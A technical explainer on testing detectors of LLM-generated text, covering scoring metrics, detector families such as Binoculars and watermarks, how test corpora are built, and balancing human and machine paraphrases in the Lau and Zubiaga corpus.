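# Testing detectors of LLM-generated text: building the dataset, mixing originals with paraphrases, and avoiding evaluation errors

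## The detection task and how detectors are scored

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that estimates whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a text. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and they write by choosing one token (a word or a fragment of a word) after another. Researchers usually treat detection as binary classification. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Wikipedia editing, gives the standard formal definition. Each text x in a corpus has a label, 0 for human and 1 for machine. The detector is a function f that assigns each text a real number. The verdict is "machine" if f(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and "human" otherwise.

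The user sets the threshold τ separately from the detector's score, so the same detector can flag many texts or few. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that a machine wrote the text. At any threshold, the detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human text that it labels machine-written, and a miss is a machine-written text that it labels human.

### Who relies on the scores

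As of 2026, several institutions act on detector scores, mostly as a reason to read the text more closely. Wiki Education ran its programme participants' Wikipedia edits through Pangram, a commercial detector, and automatically emailed anyone whose text was flagged, but it does not treat a flag as proof (*Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026). The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, used Pangram to check whether authors were following a restrictive policy on AI writing (NeurIPS, 2026). ICLR, another machine-learning conference, announced that detectors would pick out papers for its area chairs to examine, and that it would act only where a chair found concrete evidence (ICLR, 2025).

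In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) told instructors at Washington State University that it had cancelled its contract for the detector sold by Turnitin, a plagiarism-software company. The university had run 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. Turnitin claims a false positive rate of 1–2%, and Davis calculated that at 1% the software would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 pieces of work. This estimate is somewhat too high because it assumes that humans wrote every submission, but the order of magnitude is right unless machines wrote a very large share of them. Davis also reported that 33% of the hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result.

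A false accusation usually does more harm than a miss. A wrongly accused student faces a hearing and has no easy way to prove they wrote the essay, whereas a missed machine essay leaves the teacher about where they would have been without a detector. The reverse can be true when cleaning a web corpus, where throwing out a few human pages does little harm. For most uses, though, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, are right that a detector reduces harm only if its false positive rate stays low across many kinds of human writing. The problem is worse where most incoming text is human, because even a modest false positive rate can then mean that most flagged texts are human.

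### Where the score comes from

Likelihood methods use a language model as a measuring instrument. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens actually there is the text's log-perplexity, which is low when the wording is predictable. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, because generators favour probable tokens. Subject matter moves perplexity as well, however. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem: GPT-4, prompted for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, produces text that a second model finds improbable if it lacks the prompt. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for the difficulty of the context by dividing one quantity by another:

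B = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity

The cross-perplexity is the average cross-entropy between two models' next-token predictions over the same text, so it estimates how unpredictable machine-generated tokens would be at those positions. Using two versions of the open model Falcon-7B, Hans and colleagues measured a high log-perplexity for the capybara text (2.20) but a Binoculars score of 0.73, well under their threshold of 0.901. Low Binoculars scores indicate machine text, so a tester has to reverse their sign before comparing them with scores from a detector where high values indicate machine text.

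Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, get their baseline by sampling. Their program keeps the text fixed, draws alternative tokens for every position from a model's predictions (10,000 samples by default) and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the samples' log-probabilities. The score is

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

or the number of standard deviations by which the actual wording is more probable than the random alternatives. Human passages clustered near 0 in their experiments and machine passages around 3. The scoring model need not be the generator. For a closed generator a tester substitutes another model, with somewhat weaker results.

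Both scores measure how closely a text follows a language model's predictions, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote it. Human-written documents in a model's training data can therefore look machine-generated. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example.

Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and machine text from examples. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes an early one that OpenAI built by further training RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on web pages as human examples and GPT-2 outputs as machine examples. The paper's own detector, also called RADAR, is trained alongside a second model that paraphrases machine text. The paraphraser receives a reward when the detector classifies its paraphrases as human. The detector is then trained on human texts, the original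 machine texts and the paraphrases, and the two steps alternate. RADAR outputs the probability that a text is human, so its scores need reversing as well.

Pangram is a trained classifier too. Emi and Spero, who work for the company, started with a pool of about 28 million human documents dating from 2021 or earlier. After a first round of training, they ran the classifier over the pool, collected the human texts it wrongly flagged, had LLMs write matching texts, and trained it again on both. Commercial tools often don't return a single number, so the analyst has to derive one. Pangram splits a long document into windows and labels each. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) scored each book by the percentage of windows with any label other than human, and counted more than 25% as substantial AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely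 disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero can also return "mixed", which the study counted as AI. The two agreed on 88.2% of the articles, and in 108 of the 118 disagreements Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. This comparison doesn't show which detector was right, and a different rule for "mixed" could have changed the agreement rate.

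Watermark detectors look for a signal that the generator planted as it wrote. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed, each token determines, through a hash function, a pseudorandom split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the generator gives green tokens a boost when it picks the next one. Anyone with the hash function can rebuild the lists and count. If G of the text's T tokens are green, and the green list always holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

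z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If a writer doesn't know the lists, about a fraction γ of the tokens will be green. With γ = ½, a 100-token text needs 70 green tokens to reach z = 4, and unmarked text exceeds that value about three times in 100,000. The false positive rate can therefore be calculated, provided the detector skips repeated phrases, whereas the other families need a corpus of human texts to estimate theirs. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a related scheme, SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. However, a watermark detector tests only whether a text came from the marked generator, so Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) left this family out of their comparison in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*.

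### The metrics, worked on twenty scores

Suppose a detector gives ten human texts these scores:

0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.18, 0.22, 0.29, 0.35, 0.44, 0.62, 0.91

and ten machine texts these:

0.35, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.67, 0.74, 0.80, 0.86, 0.93, 0.97

At a threshold of 0.50, the false positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts that the detector labels machine-written, is two of ten, or 20%. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of machine texts that it correctly labels, nine of ten, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it correctly labels, 17 of 20, or 85%.

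Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes. For each class, precision is the share of texts with that verdict that belong to the class, recall is the share of the class that received the verdict, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The machine class has precision 9/11 and recall 9/10, so its F1 is 0.857. The human class has precision 8/9 and recall 8/10, so its F1 is 0.842. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.85.

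Moving the threshold changes all four numbers:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 90% | 85% | 0.85 |
| 0.65 | 10% | 60% | 75% | 0.74 |
| 0.92 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 0.52 |

Accuracy and macro-F1 are close in the first two rows because the classes are equal in size and neither has far more errors than the other. The two scores can differ widely when the classes are unequal. On a set of 90 human and 10 machine texts, a program that always answered "human" would have 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.47.

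AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half. The twenty scores form 100 human–machine pairs. The machine text scores higher in 86 of them and one pair ties at 0.35, so the AUROC is 0.865. Random scores would give about 0.5. A value far below that often means that the tester forgot to reverse a score. Reversing this detector's scale, for example, would give an AUROC of 0.135.

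To measure TPR at a fixed FPR, the tester sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of human texts is flagged, then finds the share of machine texts that score above it. Emi and Spero compare detectors this way because lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human writing. In the example, a 10% FPR permits one flagged human text, so the threshold must be just above 0.62, and the TPR is 60%.

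Papers more often report TPR at 1% FPR, but ten human texts are too few to measure it. Their FPR can only be a multiple of 10%, so a 1% limit allows no false positives. The threshold must then be above 0.91, the score of the highest-scoring human text, which lowers the TPR to 20%. Without that text, the TPR at the same limit would be 60%. A 1% limit allows one false positive only with at least 100 human texts, and a stable estimate needs many more because of sampling error.

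The gap between AUROC and the catch rate at a low FPR is also large in real tests. Tufts and colleagues found a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine texts at 1% FPR. The two metrics can even rank detectors in opposite orders. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) tested several detectors on texts from RAID, a benchmark of more than six million machine texts. Plain likelihood had a higher average AUROC than Binoculars (0.781 versus 0.719), but at 5% FPR it caught 8.2% of the machine texts, while Binoculars caught 37.1%. AUROC gives weight to every part of the curve, including false positive rates of 30% or 50%, which are too high for any university to use. Some detectors cannot reach a low FPR at any setting. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, could not bring the commercial detector ZeroGPT below an FPR of 16.9%.

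Dugan and colleagues also tested Binoculars at 5% FPR and found that it caught 79.6% of machine texts, more than twice the rate Jiang and colleagues later reported. Dugan and colleagues used unaltered outputs from all eleven of the benchmark's generators, while Jiang and colleagues used a smaller sample from seven. A detector's TPR depends on the texts it was tested on, and the benchmark's name alone doesn't identify those texts.

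### Four kinds of text

One thing that varies between test sets is whether anyone has reworded the texts. Lau and Zubiaga (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Human-written Paraphrases in LLM-generated Text Detection*, assembled a corpus that contains human texts, human-written paraphrases, LLM texts and LLM-written paraphrases. Crossing the author with the paraphrase status gives four cells, shown here with an invented sentence:

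| | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | The ferry stopped running in 1987, and by then most of the island's families had already left. | Most families were gone from the island before the ferry shut down in 1987. |
| **Machine** | When ferry service ended in 1987, the island had already lost much of its population. | By the time the ferry ceased operating in 1987, much of the island's population had departed. |

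The human paraphrase is a person's rewording of the human original. A model writes the machine original from a prompt on the same subject, and the machine paraphrase is a rewording of that text. A model can also reword the human original, but researchers dispute which class the result belongs to, so it falls outside the four cells. Within the four cells, a text's label depends on whether a human or a machine wrote it. Both human cells count towards the FPR and both machine cells towards the TPR. If testers record each text's cell, they can calculate each rate separately for originals and paraphrases, using the same threshold.

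## Choosing the human documents and generating the machine ones

Researchers usually build a test corpus by collecting the human documents first. They then give a language model the title, summary or opening sentence of each document and ask it to write a text on the same subject. Without this matching, a detector could separate human text from machine text by topic. Each human document is the source item for all the matched versions derived from it.

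### Where the human texts come from

The human texts should resemble the writing the detector will be used on. For RAID, Dugan and colleagues favoured domains where machine text could do harm or where generators were likely to make mistakes. They sampled nearly 2,000 documents each from paper abstracts, book summaries, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts and Wikipedia introductions, plus 1,143 film reviews.

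Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, reviewed 73 studies and found that researchers mostly used whatever human texts were available and rarely controlled for the writers' task or the editorial rules. A false positive rate measured on casual Reddit posts may therefore not hold for legal or academic prose, where the rules leave less room for individual wording. For this reason, Kirichenko's own corpus of 1,882 Russian documents includes formal academic prose and translations. None of the 73 studies had estimated a false positive rate for both of these text types in Russian.

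In the same corpus, a classifier given only the identifier of each document's source reached a median AUROC of 1.0000, because the human and machine texts came from different sources. Real detectors aren't given the identifier, but their input can still contain traces of the source, such as formatting.

The licence on the human texts determines whether other people can check a result. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, a corpus in seven languages, used sources with different terms: arXiv abstracts are in the public domain, Wikipedia requires attribution and sharing under the same licence, and WikiHow also forbids commercial use. Fivez, Daelemans and colleagues (2024), in *The CLIN33 Shared Task*, a Dutch and English detection competition, took human texts from sources such as De Standaard and The New York Times, but copyright prevented them from publishing those texts, so they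 released only the machine half. An outsider can recompute a detector's true positive rate on the released data but not its false positive rate.

Dataset builders also need evidence that people wrote the human texts, and most rely on the texts' dates. For TSM-Bench, Quaremba and colleagues used only Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They also removed bot edits and very short articles, and kept only passages with at least one reference. Some machine text could remain, as they acknowledge, because models such as GPT-2 had been available since 2019. But far fewer people wrote with language models before ChatGPT, so the cut-off removes most of the risk.

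Fivez and colleagues took their human news from 2000 to 2007 and gave the headlines to the generators, so GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote about topics such as the dispute between Gazprom and the media owner Vladimir Gusinsky. The topics match across the human and machine classes, but because the human articles are old, the test can't show how a detector treats human writing about recent events or in a recent style.

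Old public text is also more likely to be in a generator's training data, as Wikipedia is for most large language models. A likelihood detector may then flag a human article as machine-written because its wording is predictable, as happened with the Declaration of Independence. A model given the title of a famous article may also reproduce memorised parts of it, which would then be mislabelled as machine-written. A builder can check for this by searching each machine text for long word sequences that also appear in its source item.

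Newer human text avoids some of these problems but may contain machine writing. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) cites an estimate that 13.5% of biomedical papers from 2024 were written with help from a language model. Quaremba and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated.

If even 5% of the texts labelled human are really machine-written, the true positive rate measured at a low false positive rate can be far too low. Suppose a perfect detector scores every machine text above every human one, and the tester allows a 1% false positive rate. The detector can then flag only one-fifth of the mislabelled texts, so the threshold has to sit above the scores of the other four-fifths. If the mislabelled texts resemble those in the machine class, the measured true positive rate will be about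 20% instead of 100%.

Filtering recent texts with a detector to remove machine-written ones would also discard the human texts that the detector misjudges, and the test has to count those errors. Writing produced under observation, or with a log of each keystroke, gives better evidence of human authorship, but it costs more and yields fewer documents.

### The writing task

The simplest way to keep a machine text close to its source item is to give the model the item's opening words and have it continue. The builder then has to remove the opening from the machine text, which would otherwise be partly human-written, and should also remove it from the human text to keep the comparison fair.

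Most corpora use a title instead. The RAID prompt for chat models in the abstracts domain was "Write the abstract for the academic paper titled", followed by the title. Dugan and colleagues gave the models no other human text and no instruction about length or style, because they wanted outputs like those ordinary users get. They read ten outputs per model in each domain, rewrote prompts that produced endless repetition or comments about the task, and checked again. Most models wrote less than people did. GPT-3, for instance, averaged 186 tokens per text, against 379 for the human documents.

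Wang, Mansurov and colleagues controlled length more tightly, requiring at least 1,000 characters for both human and machine texts in English. They also wrote two to eight prompts per generator, some of which asked for a particular tone, such as an explanation for a five-year-old. RAID's approach is closer to how people use chatbots, but it may let detectors identify machine texts by their length.

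Fivez and colleagues went further for newspaper columns. They gave the model four to seven real columns by the author it was to imitate, a description of that author's style, and the opening of a news story as the topic. Different researchers wrote the prompts for different genres. This imitates the variety of real users, but if a detector does badly on columns, nobody can tell whether the genre or the prompt is responsible.

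Many people use language models for narrower tasks than writing a whole text. Quaremba and colleagues built TSM-Bench around four such tasks, which they chose from surveys of Wikipedia editors: writing the first paragraph of a section, continuing an unfinished paragraph, summarising an article, and rewording a biased passage in a neutral tone. Six generators performed these tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Each generator produced one text for each of the 25,485 human texts, for a total of 152,910 machine texts.

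For a first paragraph, GPT-4o wrote questions about the content of the human paragraph, a program searched the web for relevant passages, and the generator received the questions and passages. In a trial on English text, this method raised the output's similarity to the human paragraph from 0.18 to 0.47 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Quaremba and colleagues selected their prompts mainly by such similarity scores, which makes the benchmark harder. The surveys support the choice of tasks, but they don't establish that editors usually write prompts this detailed.

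The researchers then tested four ready-made detectors on English texts by GPT-4o. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write Wikipedia articles from only a title. The table gives each detector's accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Desklib and e5-small are trained classifiers that had done well in a competition on RAID.

| Task given to GPT-4o | Binoculars | Desklib | RADAR | e5-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
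| Article from a title | 97% | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| First paragraph of a section | 56% | 73% | 61% | 68% |
| Continuation of a paragraph | 47% | 67% | 58% | 68% |
| Summary of an article | 58% | 72% | 54% | 70% |
| Neutral rewording | 53% | 55% | 55% | 56% |

Length may explain part of the drop, since the title prompt asked for a whole article and the tasks produced paragraphs or single sentences. Length clearly matters in the rewording task, where detectors trained on the benchmark averaged 64.0% accuracy on English sentences and 79.7% on English paragraphs. But it can't explain the whole drop, because the same trained detectors averaged 86.8% on first paragraphs and 90.9% on summaries, so these texts contain usable evidence that the ready-made detectors missed. The rewording results also depend on a disputed label, because the benchmark counts a human sentence as machine text once a model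 has revised it.

Quaremba and colleagues next tested how well a detector trained on one kind of corpus works on others. They trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, as a classifier on first paragraphs and summaries in English. It scored 90.7% on new texts of the same kind, 92.8% on Wikipedia articles with machine versions generated from titles, 88.8% on news and 87.5% on reviews. When trained on the Wikipedia articles instead, it scored 100% on similar articles but 50.2% on the paragraphs and summaries, no better than guessing. The gap was smaller in Vietnamese, where the classifier trained on articles scored 75.8% on paragraphs and summaries.

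A classifier trained on English continuations scored 92.0% on continuations but about 50% on each of the other three editing tasks. A corpus meant to represent AI-assisted editing therefore needs several tasks, and the evaluation should report a separate result for each.

In these comparisons, the amount of human material in the prompt changes along with the task. Kirichenko isolated the effect of the prompt's wording. Four models each performed 45 writing tasks under three sets of instructions, ranging from a neutral technical specification to a request to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko then used four scoring methods to compare texts that the same model had written for the same task. Changing the wording moved the scores from three methods, including a trained classifier and a likelihood method, in the human direction, while the fourth, a language model acting as a judge,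 rated the texts as more machine-like. A result from one prompt wording may therefore not hold for another, and the direction of the error depends on the detector.

### Generators and decoding settings

Decoding settings determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to come up again. If x is a token's raw score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, then the token's probability is proportional to

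exp(x / (T × θ)) if the token has already appeared, and exp(x / T) if it has not

where θ is the penalty. Dugan and colleagues used θ = 1.2.

RAID uses the titles of 14,971 human documents to prompt eleven models. Six open models each generated four texts per title, using greedy decoding and sampling, with and without a repetition penalty. Five closed models didn't offer the penalty, so they each generated two. This produced 34 outputs per human document, or 509,014 machine texts. The researchers then made eleven altered copies of every human and machine text, bringing the total to 6,287,820.

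At a 5% false positive rate, adding a repetition penalty lowered the share of machine texts that detectors caught by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral 7B wrote with sampling and the penalty. A dataset built with only one chatbot's default settings would not reveal this failure.

Detectors also did worse on text from base models than on text from chat models. A base model has learned only to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Binoculars detected 62.3% of the texts from the base version of Mistral and 91.7% of those from the chat version. For MPT, another open model, the figures were 45.2% and 70.8%. The base and chat models received differently worded prompts, so the extra training may not account for the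 whole difference. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B continue the first sentences of human documents. GPTZero gave the base model's continuations an average human probability of 96.7%, compared with 30.3% for the instruction-tuned version. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared the effect of the generator with the effect of altering the text. They ran nine detectors on a sample of RAID and calculated an AUROC for each of 22 setups, which paired each of the eleven generators with greedy decoding and with sampling. On unaltered text, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 for ChatGPT and 0.430 for MPT with sampling. This gap of 0.570 is about three times the largest loss from any alteration, which was 0.181 for replacing words with synonyms. For eight of the nine detectors,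 the generator gap was larger than the loss from the worst alteration. Every detector did best on a greedy setup and worst on a sampled one.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between generators relative to the loss from each alteration. The sample had 720 machine texts, an average of about 33 for each of the 22 setups. Taking the highest and lowest of 22 noisy results makes the gap look wider, while the loss from each alteration is averaged over all the generators. But sampling error in groups of about 33 is roughly 0.05, far too small to produce a gap of 0.570, and the catch rates on the full benchmark also suggest that the gap is real.

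An AUROC of 0.430 means Binoculars usually gave the sampled MPT texts more human-looking scores than the human texts. MPT's writing was unusually hard to predict. Using LLaMA 7B, Dugan and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 14.0 for MPT across all its settings, compared with 9.1 for people and 3.4 for ChatGPT. A detector that relies on predictable wording to identify machine text will do poorly on a generator like this.

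The mix of generators can therefore determine the headline score. If all the machine texts are compared with the same human texts, the overall AUROC is the average of the generators' separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of texts from each. Given the two Binoculars results above, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.943 on a corpus that is 90% ChatGPT and 10% sampled MPT, and 0.715 on an even split. A builder should match the proportions to those of the intended use where they are known, and always report results for each generator separately.

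The mix of models also goes out of date. RAID's "ChatGPT" is a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, and the researchers generated all their texts in November of that year. They expected the corpus to become outdated and planned to release new versions. A detector's high score on RAID is weak evidence that it can detect text from a model released in 2026.

### Corpora that share their human texts

Many corpora look independent but reuse the same human documents. M4 paired 3,000 human texts from most of its sources with outputs from up to six generators. *M4GT-Bench* (2024) extended M4, enlarging its main English task to 65,177 human texts and 73,288 machine texts. M4 was also the basis of *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (2024), a detection competition. The organisers of another competition, at COLING 2025, added texts from newer generators to that data. Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that each release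 took its human texts from the one before. Six of the ten sets of scientific texts they examined came from this family.

A detector that does well on the arXiv abstracts in all three releases has therefore not passed three independent tests. The machine texts differ, but the false positive rates come from overlapping human writing, so any unusual feature of that writing can recur in each test. The releases also share a flaw, since their human abstracts kept line breaks from the original files, which helped to distinguish them from the machine texts. Sharing human texts is useful for comparing generators, because the human texts can't then cause a change in the score. To replicate a false positive rate, however, a researcher needs new human documents from another source.

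To build the English data for the COLING competition, Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*) merged M4GT-Bench with HC3 and MAGE, removed repeated texts, and divided the rest at random into training and development sets. A RoBERTa classifier trained on this data had an accuracy of 96.2% on the development set, which came from the same collections, and 74.9% on the final test set, which came from others. The final test also used different generators and tasks, so the drop can't be attributed to the human sources alone. But the development score alone would have been very misleading about how well the classifier handles unfamiliar text.

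Between the two, the organisers used another set, on which the classifier scored 83.1%. All the human texts in this set came from RAID and all the machine texts came from another collection, LLM-DetectAIve, so the score could partly reflect differences between the collections rather than between human and machine writing.

Copying data can also introduce errors. Shill and Nandi found that in one ready-made evaluation set from DetectRL, another detection benchmark, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contained machine text. The source files had the correct labels, but the benchmark's creators introduced the error when they prepared the set. Anyone reusing a corpus should check a sample of its texts against the original source before trusting the labels.

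### What the dataset card must record

A dataset card is the documentation that accompanies a published corpus. Small omissions can be impossible to repair later. The RAID paper, for example, gives GPT-3's identifier as text-davinci-002 in one place and text-davinci-003 in another. By January 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn the second of these, so nobody can settle the question by generating the texts again. Cohere, which supplied two of RAID's other generators, doesn't give its model versions at all, which makes the query date especially important. The card should record:

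- the source, licence and publication date of every human document, with the evidence that a person wrote it
- any earlier corpus that contained the document, and an identifier linking it to all its matched versions
- the exact name and version of each generator, whether it is a base or chat model, and the date of the query
- the full prompt, including any human text or retrieved material in it
- the decoding method, temperature, penalties and length limits
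- every cleaning or filtering step, with the number of texts removed from each class
- the number of texts for each combination of domain, writing task, generator and decoding setting

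## Adding human and machine paraphrases in equal numbers

A corpus of matched human and machine originals tests a detector only on text that nobody has reworded. To test it on reworded text, researchers have usually run the machine originals through a paraphrasing program and left the human ones alone, a gap that Lau and Zubiaga noticed in earlier studies. Every paraphrase then comes from the machine class, so nobody can tell from the scores whether the detector is responding to the author or to the rewording.

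### Separating authorship from rewording

Suppose a detector gives the four kinds of text these average scores, where higher means more machine-like:

| | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Machine** | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In this invented example, machine authorship adds 0.4 to the score and rewording adds 0.3. A tester who had only human originals and machine paraphrases would see a gap of 0.7 and would probably attribute all of it to authorship. With all four cells, the tester can measure the two effects separately. Comparing human with machine text within each column gives a difference of 0.4 both times, and comparing originals with paraphrases within each row gives 0.3 both times.

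The same mistake can make a detector look worse than it is. If rewording lowered scores by 0.3, human originals and machine paraphrases would differ by only 0.1, even though machine authorship added 0.4. Rewording may also raise human scores and lower machine scores, which a tester can see only by examining the four cells separately.

Filling all four cells isn't enough if paraphrases make up a larger share of one class than of the other. Take a program that detects nothing but rewording and gives every paraphrase a 1 and every original a 0. If p is the share of paraphrases among the machine texts and q is their share among the human texts, then

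AUROC = ½ + (p − q) / 2

With 300 texts in each class, the program would get these results:

| Human originals / paraphrases | Machine originals / paraphrases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 300 / 0 | 0 / 300 | 1.00 |
| 270 / 30 | 30 / 270 | 0.90 |
| 300 / 0 | 150 / 150 | 0.75 |
| 200 / 100 | 200 / 100 | 0.50 |
| 150 / 150 | 150 / 150 | 0.50 |

This program ignores authorship completely, yet an AUROC of 0.90 would make it look like a good detector of machine text. The last two rows show that the share of paraphrases only has to be the same among human and machine texts. Equal cells are still better because they give the most precise comparison for a given number of texts. If scores vary equally in both cells, splitting 300 human texts 270 to 30 makes the standard error of the difference between originals and paraphrases about two-thirds larger than an even split does. The shares should also match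 within each source. The comparison would be unfair if most human paraphrases were tweets and most machine paraphrases were news, even if the totals were equal. Equal cells don't reflect the mix of texts a detector is used on in practice, so the pooled score doesn't predict its performance there.

Even when the numbers are equal, people usually reword the human texts and a model rewords the machine texts. A detector that picks up traces of the paraphrasing program will therefore do well, because only machine texts carry them. To distinguish the effect of the original author from that of the paraphraser, the dataset also needs machine text reworded by people and human text reworded by a model. Lau and Zubiaga mention people rewording machine text as a reason for their study, but their corpus contains no such texts.

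### How Lau and Zubiaga built their corpus

Lau and Zubiaga took the pairs of human texts for their corpus, the Human & LLM Paraphrase Collection (HLPC), from four existing datasets rather than asking people to write paraphrases. These were the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which consists of news sentences; XSum, which has BBC articles with one-sentence summaries; Quora Question Pairs (QQP); and MultiPIT, a set of tweets. All four predate the surge in generative AI, so Lau and Zubiaga assumed that people had written everything in them.

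Where a dataset labelled its pairs as paraphrases or non-paraphrases, they kept only the paraphrases. They dropped texts with fewer than 10 tokens (30 for XSum) because they needed the opening words as prompts. They also dropped texts with more than 512 tokens, which were too long for one of the generators. They then randomly drew 150 human originals and 150 human paraphrases from the rest.

Lau and Zubiaga produced the machine originals by giving two base models, GPT2-XL and OPT, the first five tokens of each human original, or the first 30 for XSum, and letting the models continue. Each model wrote one version with the green-list watermark and one without. The paper gives OPT's size as 1.3 billion parameters in its method section and 13 billion in its conclusion, so anyone reproducing the texts would have to check which is right.

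Two paraphrasing models then reworded the machine originals. One was DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model trained specifically to paraphrase. It can take the surrounding text into account, but Lau and Zubiaga ran it without context because they lacked the computing power. The other was a version of BART, a general language model, further trained on three paraphrase datasets. Each paraphraser worked for five rounds, rewording its own previous output from the second round on. Because the human "paraphrases" in XSum are summaries, a separate model first summarised the machine articles, and the paraphrasers then reworded those summaries.

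Two generators, two watermark settings, two paraphrasers and five rounds give 40 sets of machine paraphrases. Lau and Zubiaga tested one set at a time, with 150 texts in each of the four cells. If they had pooled the sets, machine paraphrases would have far outnumbered human ones.

The total size is less clear. They describe a final dataset of 600 documents, in four cells of 150, but they also report separate results for each of the four sources and give 600 as the sample size for a full test. The 150 is therefore probably the number per cell for each source, which would make 1,200 human texts in all. If the 150 texts in each cell were instead split across the four sources, each source would have only about 37 texts per cell, and misjudging one human text would change that cell's false positive rate by almost three percentage points.

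The machine originals have two flaws that a dataset builder could easily avoid. In the examples that Lau and Zubiaga print, every machine text still begins with the prompt "The dollar rose 0.", which a journalist wrote. Those five human tokens make up a quarter of a 20-token sentence, though they would matter little in a long article. One example also breaks off after "The dollar index", presumably because the model reached its length limit. Most news sentences are complete, so a detector could use the missing ending to identify the machine text.

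### Length

The four cells have equal numbers of texts, but the average length of the texts differs greatly between cells. The table shows each cell's average number of tokens across the four sources. The two human figures are estimates based on the averages that Lau and Zubiaga give for single sources and for the whole human set.

| | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | about 80 | about 16 |
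| **Machine** | about 120 | 24 after one round of DIPPER, 16 after five |

XSum causes most of the difference in length between human originals and human paraphrases. Its articles average 269 tokens and its summaries 22, while in the other three sources both originals and paraphrases average between 12 and 23 tokens. For machine text, summarising accounts for part of the drop from 120 to 24 tokens, and DIPPER's tendency to shorten text accounts for the further drop to 16 over the later rounds.

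Comparing originals with paraphrases across the whole corpus therefore largely means comparing long texts with short ones, and detectors generally do worse on short texts. Suppose that 70% of a text's tokens are on a watermark detector's green list, when chance would put 50% there. At 120 tokens, the z-score is about 4.4, which is very strong evidence of a watermark. At 24 tokens, the same percentage gives a z-score of about 2.0, and roughly one unmarked text in 40 would score that high. A tester who saw the score fall would probably blame the paraphraser for replacing green words, but the shorter length alone could have caused the drop.

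### Whether the paraphrases keep the meaning

To check the quality of the paraphrases, Lau and Zubiaga used a model that turns each text into a vector, called an embedding. They measured the similarity of each pair of texts as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, and texts with the same meaning should score close to 1.

| Pairs compared | Mean similarity |
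|---|---|
| Human pairs from MRPC, QQP and MultiPIT | above 0.7 for each |
| Human pairs from XSum | 0.383 |
| Machine originals and BART, round 1 | 0.80 |
| Machine originals and BART, round 5 | 0.785 |
| Machine originals and DIPPER, round 1 | 0.727 |
| Machine originals and DIPPER, round 5 | 0.501 |

XSum's low score is unsurprising, since one sentence can't restate a whole article. Lau and Zubiaga count its summaries as paraphrases because they use a dictionary definition of paraphrasing as rewriting something in a simpler and shorter form. In *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, Nighojkar and Licato (2021) use a stricter definition, under which two sentences are paraphrases only if each implies the other. A summary doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't imply the article's details. The stricter definition suits detector testing better because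 it separates rewording from shortening, and it excludes XSum from the paraphrase cells.

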